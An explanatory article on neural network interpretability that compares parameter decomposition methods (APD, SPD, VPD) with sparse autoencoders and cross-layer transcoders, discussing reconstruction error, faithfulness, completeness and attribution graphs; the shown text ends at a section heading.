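# Exact weight reconstruction and dictionary reconstruction error in neural network interpretability

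## Weights, activations and what a reconstruction can miss

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers need to divide the network into parts that a person can study one at a time, but there is no obvious way to do this, and two families of methods offer different divisions. Sparse dictionaries, which include sparse autoencoders and transcoders, approximate a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, with some error. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. The exact sum is a guarantee about the weights, but most questions about a model concern what it does on some input.

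### Transformers and superposition

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. In its simplest form it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

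x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each sublayer adds its output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. They say that sublayers "read from" and "write to" this stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability the model gives each token of coming next.

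The weights are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The activations are the vectors the model computes as it runs, and they differ between inputs and between tokens.

Few neurons in language models stand for a single concept, and many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

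Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Packing features this way causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Interference does less harm when features are rare, because few are then active together and the nonlinear function can filter out small errors. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but most of the later methods take superposition as their starting point.

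### Sparse dictionaries and dark matter

If features are directions and there are more of them than neurons, one way to look for them is to learn a long list of directions and allow only a few to be active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for an activation vector x. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form:

h = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

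x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The vector h has far more entries than x, and nearly all of them are zero on any one input. Each column of W_dec is a learned direction, and the corresponding entry of h sets how much of it goes into the reconstruction x̂. Training lowers the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping h sparse, either through a penalty on active entries or through a function σ that keeps only the k largest.

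A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder therefore approximates a step of the model's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

None of these is exact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports results for CLTs trained at the AI company Anthropic. On an 18-layer research model, a CLT with 10 million features had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active per token.

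Researchers often call what is missing "dark matter". The phrase comes from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where it meant features too rare for any dictionary to find. Anthropic had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features in a Claude model, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops in the city. Olah guessed that a neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, which implies at least a hundred times more features, each correspondingly rarer in the data. Engels and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for all the variance in the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained, whatever its cause. This wider use doesn't assume that the missing part consists of features.

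### Rank-one matrices

Parameter decomposition starts from the weight matrices. Its basic unit is the rank-one matrix, the outer product u vᵀ of two vectors. Multiplying it by an activation x gives u(v·x), a vector along the direction u scaled by how much of the direction v is present in x. A rank-one matrix is about as simple as a piece of a weight matrix can be.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it. There is no largest number. The pentagon network shows why a longer sum can be the better one. Its first matrix W has two rows and five columns, so its rank is two. One could write it as a sum of two rank-one matrices, one for each row, but most inputs would then need both. One can also write

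W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ + w₄e₄ᵀ + w₅e₅ᵀ

where wᵢ is the i-th column and eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 3 is present in the input, the other four terms multiply to zero and their removal changes nothing. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tested an early form of parameter decomposition on this kind of network and recovered one component per feature, up to a small error.

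For larger networks, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, and allows more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Much of the same team, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, later applied a successor method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. That paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), splits 24 weight matrices into a total of 38,912 subcomponents, although the ranks of those matrices add up to at most 18,432.

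Requiring an exact sum does not determine the subcomponents, because infinitely many sets of rank-one matrices add up to the same W. The whole matrix left in one piece also satisfies the sum. Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is also perfectly accurate, but is needlessly long and made of parts with mixed meanings. The methods therefore also require that few subcomponents matter on any one input, and they train a function that predicts, for each subcomponent and input, a causal importance between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that one should be able to ablate the subcomponent. Ablating a part means removing its contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average value, and observing the effect on the output. A mask between 0 and 1 removes only some of the contribution.

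### Two bookkeeping equations

Both families of methods keep an account of what they fail to capture.

| What the method splits | Equation | Leftover term |
|---|---|---|
| An activation vector | x = x̂ + e(x) | Dictionary error e(x), different for each input |
| A weight matrix | W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ | Delta component Δ, the same for all inputs |

For a transcoder, the left side of the equation in the upper row is the MLP's true output, and the predicted output replaces x̂.

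Both equations hold by definition, so only the size and content of the leftover term are informative. Even an untrained dictionary satisfies the upper equation with a large e(x), and random rank-one matrices satisfy the lower one with a large Δ. In the 2025 version of the method, the subcomponents summed to the weights only approximately, and a term in the training loss penalized the gap. The 2026 version still penalizes the gap but also adds Δ as a separate component, which makes the sum exact.

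Anyone with the weights can compute the leftover Δ once and measure it without running the model. The dictionary error exists only on particular inputs, so a researcher has to run the model to see it, and a dictionary that fits one set of texts well may fit another badly. The effect of Δ also varies with the input, because Δ contributes Δx for an activation x. A matrix that is small on average can still have a large effect on an unusual x.

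### Three meanings of "faithful"

Braun and colleagues call a decomposition faithful when its components sum to the original weights. The 2026 paper renames this property parameter faithfulness. With all its components switched on, a parameter-faithful decomposition has the same weights as the original network, so it behaves the same way. Matching outputs don't establish parameter faithfulness, because two networks with different weights can give the same outputs.

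More commonly, "faithful" means that outputs match, but papers measure the match in different ways. Dunefsky and colleagues use the word for both the squared error between a transcoder's output and the MLP's and the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss when the transcoder replaces the MLP. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. Other papers use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

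These measures can rank replacements differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, replaced the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model, either with transcoders or with only the most active neurons followed by a learned linear correction. The neuron version had a much larger reconstruction error than the transcoders but a lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The comparison is not quite even, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence. But further additions to the neuron version reduced its reconstruction error without improving its KL divergence, so some improvements in a dictionary's reconstruction seem not to affect the model's predictions.

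Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger requirement because the description must also produce the output the same way the model does. Two programs may both multiply correctly, one by looking up a table and the other by repeated addition. Their answers are identical, but disabling the addition routine would make only the second fail. Tests of mechanistic faithfulness use similar interventions. Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in their replacement model, make the corresponding change in the real one, and compare the effects. They need such a test because, for a given prompt, they add the dictionary errors back in as error nodes, so the outputs match exactly whether or not the mechanisms do. They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

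In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues state the requirement in terms of ablations, saying that every subset of components that includes the causally important ones should be enough to compute the output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines a similar property, "explanatory faithfulness", which is relative to a distribution of inputs and may hold only approximately.

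### A precise meaning of "complete"

The word "complete" is equally loose. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines completeness as the share of a behaviour that the identified components account for. Suitable measures include recovered loss and unexplained variance. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a much stricter definition.

"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. In the paper's example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measures performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 for the full model. It identifies a circuit, a subset of the model's parts, made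 up of 26 attention heads. Ablating the attention heads outside the circuit left 87% of the full model's logit difference.

That is a test of matching outputs, and Wang and colleagues saw that it could miss things. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either one works. C₁ alone matches the model's output perfectly, but an account that omits C₂ leaves out half of the machinery. Their completeness criterion deals with this case. Write F(M) for the performance of the model and F(C) for that of the circuit. For every set K of parts of the circuit, the incompleteness score

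|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the whole of C₁, the circuit has nothing left while the model carries on with C₂, and the score is large.

Something like this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. After they added these backup heads to their circuit, incompleteness scores were low for random choices of K and for choices that removed a whole class of heads. But a greedy search for bad cases still found sets with scores up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's entire performance. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so nobody can check them all, and a good score from random sampling is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

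The example of the two parallel circuits also shows how Wang and colleagues' criterion differs from the ablation test for subcomponents. With C₁ intact, the output is correct whether C₂ is on, off or partly on. A decomposition could therefore give C₂ a causal importance of zero and still pass the ablation test, which never removes the parts marked as important. Wang and colleagues' criterion removes those parts, so it would reveal the omission.

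### From the weights to the explanation

On a given input, let A be the set of subcomponents that a decomposition marks as active. The product of the weight matrix and the activation then has three parts:

Wx = Σ_(c in A) u_c(v_c·x) + Σ_(c not in A) u_c(v_c·x) + Δx

An explanation in terms of the active subcomponents covers only the first sum. Setting Δ to zero removes the last term but leaves the middle one, which comes from the inactive subcomponents. Leaving it out of the explanation is harmless if those subcomponents read nothing from x or if later layers cancel what they write. So an explanation may be incomplete even when the weights are reconstructed exactly.

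*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 for the original 67-million-parameter model. With every subcomponent switched on and Δ left out, the loss is 2.72, so very little of the model's performance depends on Δ. The loss rises to 2.94 when only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero stay on, and to 3.02 when the cut-off is 0.5.

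## The case for components that sum to the weights

The sum of all the subcomponents could matter even if the active ones reproduce an output only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a subcomponent is a piece of the model itself, whereas a dictionary is a separate model trained to imitate it. They also argue that if the subcomponents add up to the weights and pass a demanding ablation test, researchers can combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network.

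### A piece of the model or a substitute for it

A transcoder maps an MLP's input to its output, usually with many more hidden units than the MLP and often with a different nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it can therefore carry out computations that the original layer could not perform with any weights. To be confident that the transcoder works as the layer does, a researcher would need to match the transcoder's design to the form of the layer's computation. That requires already knowing roughly what the form is, which is largely what the researcher was trying to find out.

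Subcomponents are in effect a new set of coordinates for the weights, and using them doesn't change the network's architecture. Any weighted sum of them is a matrix of the same shape as W, so a researcher can replace W with it and run the network with the same attention heads, neurons and nonlinear functions.

According to the same paper, this has practical consequences. Anyone who wants to edit a model has to change its weights, and a list of transcoder features doesn't identify which weights to change. It is also hard to use a substitute to predict how the model will behave on texts unlike those used to fit the substitute. The point about editing is more secure than the one about prediction, because a parameter decomposition also depends on its training texts. Its subcomponents sum to W on every text, but the training texts determine how the method splits W and which subcomponents appear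 to matter.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a layer that only applies a linear map. A transcoder can keep lowering its training loss by describing this layer with more and more features, each active on fewer inputs, even though the layer does one simple thing. Researchers call this feature splitting. Braun and colleagues argue that components can't split this way if they have to sum to the weights.

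The pentagon network shows how requiring the components to sum to the weights prevents this. Its five features lie along five directions in a plane, w₁ to w₅, which we take to have length 1. Suppose a middle layer passes the plane on unchanged, so its matrix is the identity I. A dictionary could describe this layer with five features, each of which reads one direction and writes the same direction back. The corresponding rank-one matrices are wᵢwᵢᵀ, and each gives the right output for its own direction, but they sum to 2.5 I. Dividing them all by 2.5 corrects the sum, but then each matrix supplies only 40% of the output for its own direction and the other four supply the rest. Two perpendicular rank-one matrices are enough to sum to I.

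Bushnaq and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025. They inserted an identity matrix into the pentagon network and allowed 20 subcomponents for each matrix. Their method used five for the first matrix, one per feature, and two for the identity matrix, and shrank the others to almost nothing. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, it used 40 for the first matrix and 10 for the identity matrix. These results support the argument, although they come from toy networks in which the right answer is known in advance.

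Keeping the original architecture also helps with attention. Braun and colleagues say that some error will always remain when a transcoder approximates a layer with a very different nonlinear function, such as the softmax that attention heads use to weight earlier tokens. Parameter decomposition keeps the softmax and splits only the matrices around it, so the same procedure works for attention and MLPs.

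*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, where this line of work began, argues more generally that methods which decompose activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations that the model may not use. Data have their own structure, and a model may pass it along without using it. A reader of the post gave an example that also applies to transcoders. If activations lie along a complicated curve in a plane and an MLP simply rotates the plane, a transcoder would learn separate features for separate stretches of the curve, although the MLP rotates them all in the same way. The Apollo team agreed that ordinary transcoders have this problem.

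Other readers objected that changing a feature and seeing whether the output responds gives some evidence that the model uses it. The team conceded that its case was "not a knockdown argument", but replied that anyone who needs the model's later computations to identify its features has already given up on decomposing activations alone.

One reader objected that even someone who knows a classifier's weights perfectly can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what classes it separates. Parameter decomposition partly avoids this problem, because each subcomponent is judged by the texts on which it matters.

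### From a penalty to an exact sum

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each component is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. In their example, a network may store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers, but they contend that a single vector in the space of all weights implements it. Deleting this vector should not affect how the network handles inputs that don't need the fact.

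APD's training loss penalises the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the k components with the largest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the output by themselves. Another loss term favours low-rank components.

This method worked on toy networks but had several weaknesses. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, someone has to guess k in advance, and gradient estimates of the effect of removing a component can be badly wrong. The low-rank term also made the components too small, with about 90% of the correct length on the pentagon network, so it conflicted with the requirement that they sum to the weights.

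Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents, and the gradient estimates with a learned causal importance. It kept the loss term for the squared error between the sum of the components and the original weights. In the toy models of superposition, the subcomponents were between 99% and 103% of the correct length.

APD and SPD gave different results for a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD split the MLP's second matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on almost every input, which effectively leaves the matrix whole. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong here because k was badly chosen. Both methods trained their components to sum to the same matrix, so the sum could not show which decomposition was correct.

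Bushnaq and colleagues applied the April 2026 version, Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), to the 67-million-parameter language model. Its subcomponents sum exactly to the weights by definition. The method searches for the most damaging ablations instead of relying on random ones, and it penalizes subcomponents that matter too often.

### How VPD works

VPD keeps every subcomponent to rank one, but the delta component Δ, the part of W that they leave over, can have any rank. It could in principle contain a great deal of the model's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore penalize its size. The penalty is the mean of the squared entries of Δ, taken over all the matrices:

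L_Δ = (1/N) Σ Δᵢⱼ²

where N is the number of weights that the method decomposes. Training starts with 400 steps on this penalty alone, and afterwards the penalty has a coefficient of ten million. By the end, the mean squared entry was 0.0000024, which corresponds to a typical entry of about 0.0015. Even so, the penalty still made up about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account for general readers, says that the simple pieces "must sum together to recreate the model's original weights". Strictly, the pieces recreate the weights only when added to Δ, which is not a simple piece.

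A second network predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token. It takes no part in computing the model's output, but its predictions determine which subcomponents may be removed. In SPD, a tiny MLP for each subcomponent made this prediction from v_c·x alone, the amount of the read direction present in the activation. But whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what the rest of the model does with its output, so VPD uses an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the inputs to all 24 weight matrices at once, including those at later tokens. From the dimensions in the paper, this transformer has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model under study.

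The importance sets a lower limit on each subcomponent's mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so any amount of ablation is allowed. If g is 0.95, the method may remove up to 5% of the subcomponent. For Δ, Bushnaq and colleagues fix g at zero on every input, so its mask is simply its own r. The network then runs with the matrix

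W′(r) = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + r_Δ Δ

in place of W, with different masks at each token. The ideal is that the output stays approximately the same for every possible choice of r. VPD measures the change as the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

Nobody can try every choice, so the method samples in two ways. Stochastic sampling draws each r at random between 0 and 1, for a random selection of the 24 matrices at a time. SPD used only this kind, which proved too weak a test on language models. In adversarial sampling, an optimizer adjusts the values of r to maximize the KL divergence.

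A mask chosen by an optimizer can change the output much more than a random one. Suppose that 100 subcomponents have an importance of zero, and that 50 of them each raise a particular logit by 0.01 while the other 50 each lower it by 0.01. The logit is the same whether all of them are on or all are off. Random masks typically shift it by about 0.03, but an optimizer that keeps the 50 that raise it and removes the 50 that lower it shifts it by 0.5.

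The same example shows how an adversarial test can be too strict. In theoretical models of superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little random interference, which normally cancels out. Bushnaq and colleagues want to count such circuits as unimportant, but an unrestricted optimizer could always select the interference that points one way, so that it no longer cancels out. They therefore make it hard to tailor the masks to a single text. During training, the values of r carry over from one batch of texts to the next, with three small updates per batch. During evaluation, they search for new values but use the same ones for every text in a batch. Masks that do damage under these conditions are more likely to indicate a systematic fault in the decomposition.

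Without the importance minimality loss, the second network could predict an importance of 1 for every subcomponent, which would rule out any ablation and make every test trivial to pass. This loss sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and averages over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the loss behaves more and more like a count of the subcomponents with an importance above zero.

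A decomposition can have a low count and still be split badly. If two unrelated mechanisms write in the same direction u, their sum u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ equals u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ, which is still a rank-one matrix. The minimality loss does not favor separating them, because one or the other is needed just as often either way. The frequency minimality loss therefore penalizes frequent use disproportionately. If s is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all tokens in a batch, the penalty is s log₂(1 + s), up to a constant factor. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, the size used in training, the penalty is about 229,000 for one subcomponent that is fully important on half the tokens. For two subcomponents that are each fully important on a different quarter, the total is about 213,000, or 7% less. Bushnaq and colleagues say that some of their decompositions contained subcomponents with two unrelated roles,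 but they do not claim that this penalty is the best remedy.

The full loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Many important subcomponents per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
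| Δ penalty | A large gap between W and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

### What the sum adds to the ablation tests

Setting every r to 1, including the one for Δ, makes every mask 1, so W′ equals W exactly. Setting every r to 0 removes Δ and scales each subcomponent by its importance, which leaves the reduced model that an explanation would describe. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later paper that builds on VPD, states that each subcomponent's mask may lie anywhere from g to 1, and the mask of Δ anywhere from 0 to 1. The tests therefore cover everything between the reduced model and the original.

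Neither end of the range is a strong test alone, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a deliberately worthless decomposition that is a lookup table of the training data. For each training text, they invent a set of weights that gives the right output on that text but has nothing to do with how the model works. This component has an importance of 1 on that text and 0 on all others. They then add one last component, equal to the model's weights minus all the invented ones, with an importance of 0 everywhere. The components sum exactly to the model's weights, and on each text the only important component gives the correct output by itself.

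The lookup table fails when its inactive components are only partly ablated. On the first text, switching on the component made for the second adds a large set of unrelated weights and will almost certainly ruin the output, even though that component is supposed to be unimportant there. Braun and colleagues described a similar case in 2025, with a collection of unrelated expert networks and a last component that corrects the total. They concluded that it must be possible to ablate inactive components partly and in any combination.

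The last component in these examples has the same form as Δ. The exact sum in VPD is therefore not evidence for a decomposition until the ablation tests show that Δ and the other inactive parts are harmless to ablate. In principle, these tests should make the penalty on Δ unnecessary, since a Δ that was important to the network's computation would fail them. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the penalty because their reconstruction losses never reach zero in practice.

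Ablation tests alone cannot establish that the subcomponents are parts of the original network. Someone could train a second network with the same architecture to give the same outputs, then decompose that one. Its subcomponents might pass every ablation test, even though they are parts of the wrong network. Requiring the subcomponents to sum to the original network's weights W rules this out.

The tests also guard against misleading scores from training the subcomponents to reproduce the output with the importances themselves used as masks, or with only the important subcomponents on. Bushnaq and colleagues report that such training easily produces almost perfect scores, but they don't count these as evidence that the decomposition has captured more of the model. They leave both measures out of the training loss and use them only for monitoring.

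All of this assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in the space of its weights, and that each input uses only some of them. Braun and colleagues call the first assumption parameter linearity. They tested it on the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Removing half of the components at random raised the error only a little if they kept the components responsible for the current input, but a lot if they removed those too. Some components also helped compute a second function, so the separation was imperfect. Theories of computation in superposition predict that parameter linearity holds approximately, but Braun and colleagues regard it as an empirical question for any real network.

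Goodfire's summary says that if subcomponents sum to the network, are simple, rarely matter and still behave like the original, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The paper more cautiously calls such components strong candidates for the network's mechanisms, and adds that one would first have to accept that a language model has mechanisms in this sense. The paper's claim is easier to defend because the language-model decomposition has these properties only to some degree.

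### Joining explanations of single inputs

An explanation of one output is of limited use if it cannot be combined with explanations of others. Suppose a researcher finds a set of subcomponents, S₁, that is enough to close a bracket correctly in one text, and another set, S₂, that is enough to produce the right pronoun in a different text. A network containing both sets might still fail at one of these tasks. For example, something in S₂ might interfere with closing the bracket, and in the full model a third group of subcomponents might cancel that interference.

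The requirement on ablations excludes this. It says that any set which includes all the important subcomponents must give the same output. The union of S₁ and S₂ includes everything important for the bracket, and whatever else it contains is unimportant there. The same holds for the pronoun. So for the two texts x₁ and x₂,

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on x when only the subcomponents in S are on. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine going on in this way, first to all cases of closing brackets or choosing pronouns, then to broader kinds of text, and eventually to the whole model.

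Testing only the joint removal of all inactive parts would not be enough. Suppose that on one text, parts A and B push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so this test could mark both as unimportant. If A is important on a second text and B is not, the union of the two explanations contains A without B, which gives the wrong output on the first text. Under VPD's requirement, A and B both count as important on the first text, because removing only one of them would change the output.

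The guarantee is most informative for unions of moderate size. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use have an importance above zero at a given token. As a researcher includes more texts, the union grows towards the full set. With the full set on, the network is nearly the original model anyway, because the components sum to the original weights. Matching outputs are then no longer informative, and the value of the account depends on whether people understand the individual subcomponents and how they interact.

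It is also unclear how closely a decomposition must meet the requirement. In the language model, a long enough search still finds ablations of supposedly unimportant parts that ruin the output, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for joining explanations on a large scale. They suggest judging it by the ablations people would want to make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter only on biological texts. Removing them is very unlikely to cause the accidental interference on some unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would misbehave on that text and few others. A systematic fault in the decomposition would be more serious, because the same edit could change the model's behaviour on many texts unrelated to biology.

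## The case for sparse dictionaries with a visible error term

Researchers who trace circuits with sparse dictionaries accept that the reconstruction is never exact. They think an approximate account is useful if people can interpret its parts and see how much is missing on each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues described Anthropic's version of the method, circuit tracing, in March 2025. A companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a frontier model at the time, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Haiku is far larger than the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into subcomponents.

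### Error nodes before circuit tracing

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already included the dictionary error in the circuit. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Since x = x̂ + e(x) holds exactly, Marks and colleagues could treat both the active features and the error as steps in the model's computation, and estimate how much each one affects the output.

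They tested this on subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They kept the features and errors with the largest estimated effects on this choice, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the performance. When they built circuits out of neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

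Marks and colleagues say that this comparison isn't fair, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. So they repeated the measurement without error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Removing only the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage, probably because the residual stream carries everything that passes from one layer to the next.

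In the opposite test, ablating just a few feature nodes while leaving every error node in place eliminated the model's performance on the task. So the errors could not produce the behaviour without the features, although the features also needed the errors. Circuits built with better SAEs tended to depend less on error nodes.

This incomplete account was still good enough for a practical task. Marks and colleagues took a classifier of people's professions that had been trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They ablated the features in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and then to 93.1% after they retrained the classifier.

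### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Circuit tracing uses transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear function with its own features, so a researcher can calculate how one feature affects another without approximating what the MLP does in between.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use CLTs, whose features can also write to later layers. Let x_l be the residual stream at layer l and y_l the MLP's true output there. The CLT computes

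a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_(k ≤ l) W_dec,k→l a_k

The vector a_l contains the activations of the features in layer l. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The reconstruction ŷ_l is the sum of what the features in layer l and all earlier layers write to layer l.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_l ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖²

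L_sparsity = λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_l,i‖ a_l,i)

Here d_l,i concatenates the vectors that feature i of layer l writes, one for each layer it writes to. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the second loss than a moderately active one, and the loss is close to a count of active features. Without the factor ‖d_l,i‖, training could lower this loss by shrinking the activations and lengthening the written vectors to compensate. The constant λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

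The first loss requires a match at every layer, not just at the final output. Ameisen and colleagues hope this makes the CLT more likely to compute things the way the model does, though they say it doesn't guarantee this.

The main reason to let features write across layers is that models often have similar features in many layers. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a graph made with ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced all of them with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but the CLT may therefore have a different causal structure from the model.

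CLTs need a lot of compute because each feature has a separate output vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 GPU. They trained their largest CLT for Haiku on about 16 billion tokens.

### From a substitute model to exact outputs

A replacement model swaps all of a model's MLPs for the CLT's reconstructions and keeps the attention heads unchanged. With the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts.

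The prompts were harder than average, since Ameisen and colleagues included only those where the original model gave the right token with less than 80% confidence. The test is also strict because errors build up: a mistake at one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT then receives activations unlike any in its training data. But a substitute that disagrees with the model half the time can't by itself explain a particular output.

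For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. They also record its MLP outputs and the numbers by which it divides the residual stream to control its scale. The local model fixes the attention patterns and these divisors at their recorded values. At every layer and token, it also adds the difference y_l − ŷ_l between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls these additions "layer-specific error corrections".

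With the corrections added, the outputs match the original model's exactly. The first MLP layer receives the same input as in the original model, and its reconstruction plus the correction equals the true output. The next layer then also receives the right input, and so on up to the logits. The corrections are constants specific to one prompt, so the match doesn't hold for other prompts, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

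An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. It contains the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output logits. Once the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A feature s with activation a_s contributes a_s w_st to a later feature t, where w_st is the total weight of all connections between them through the residual stream and the attention heads.

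The graph has one error node for each layer and token. An error node contributes to later nodes as a feature does, but it has no incoming edges because nothing in the graph accounts for its value. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present an open-source version of the method in *circuit-tracer*, warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence in it starts at error nodes.

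Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for outputting that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features for outputting "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed.

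### The replacement and completeness scores

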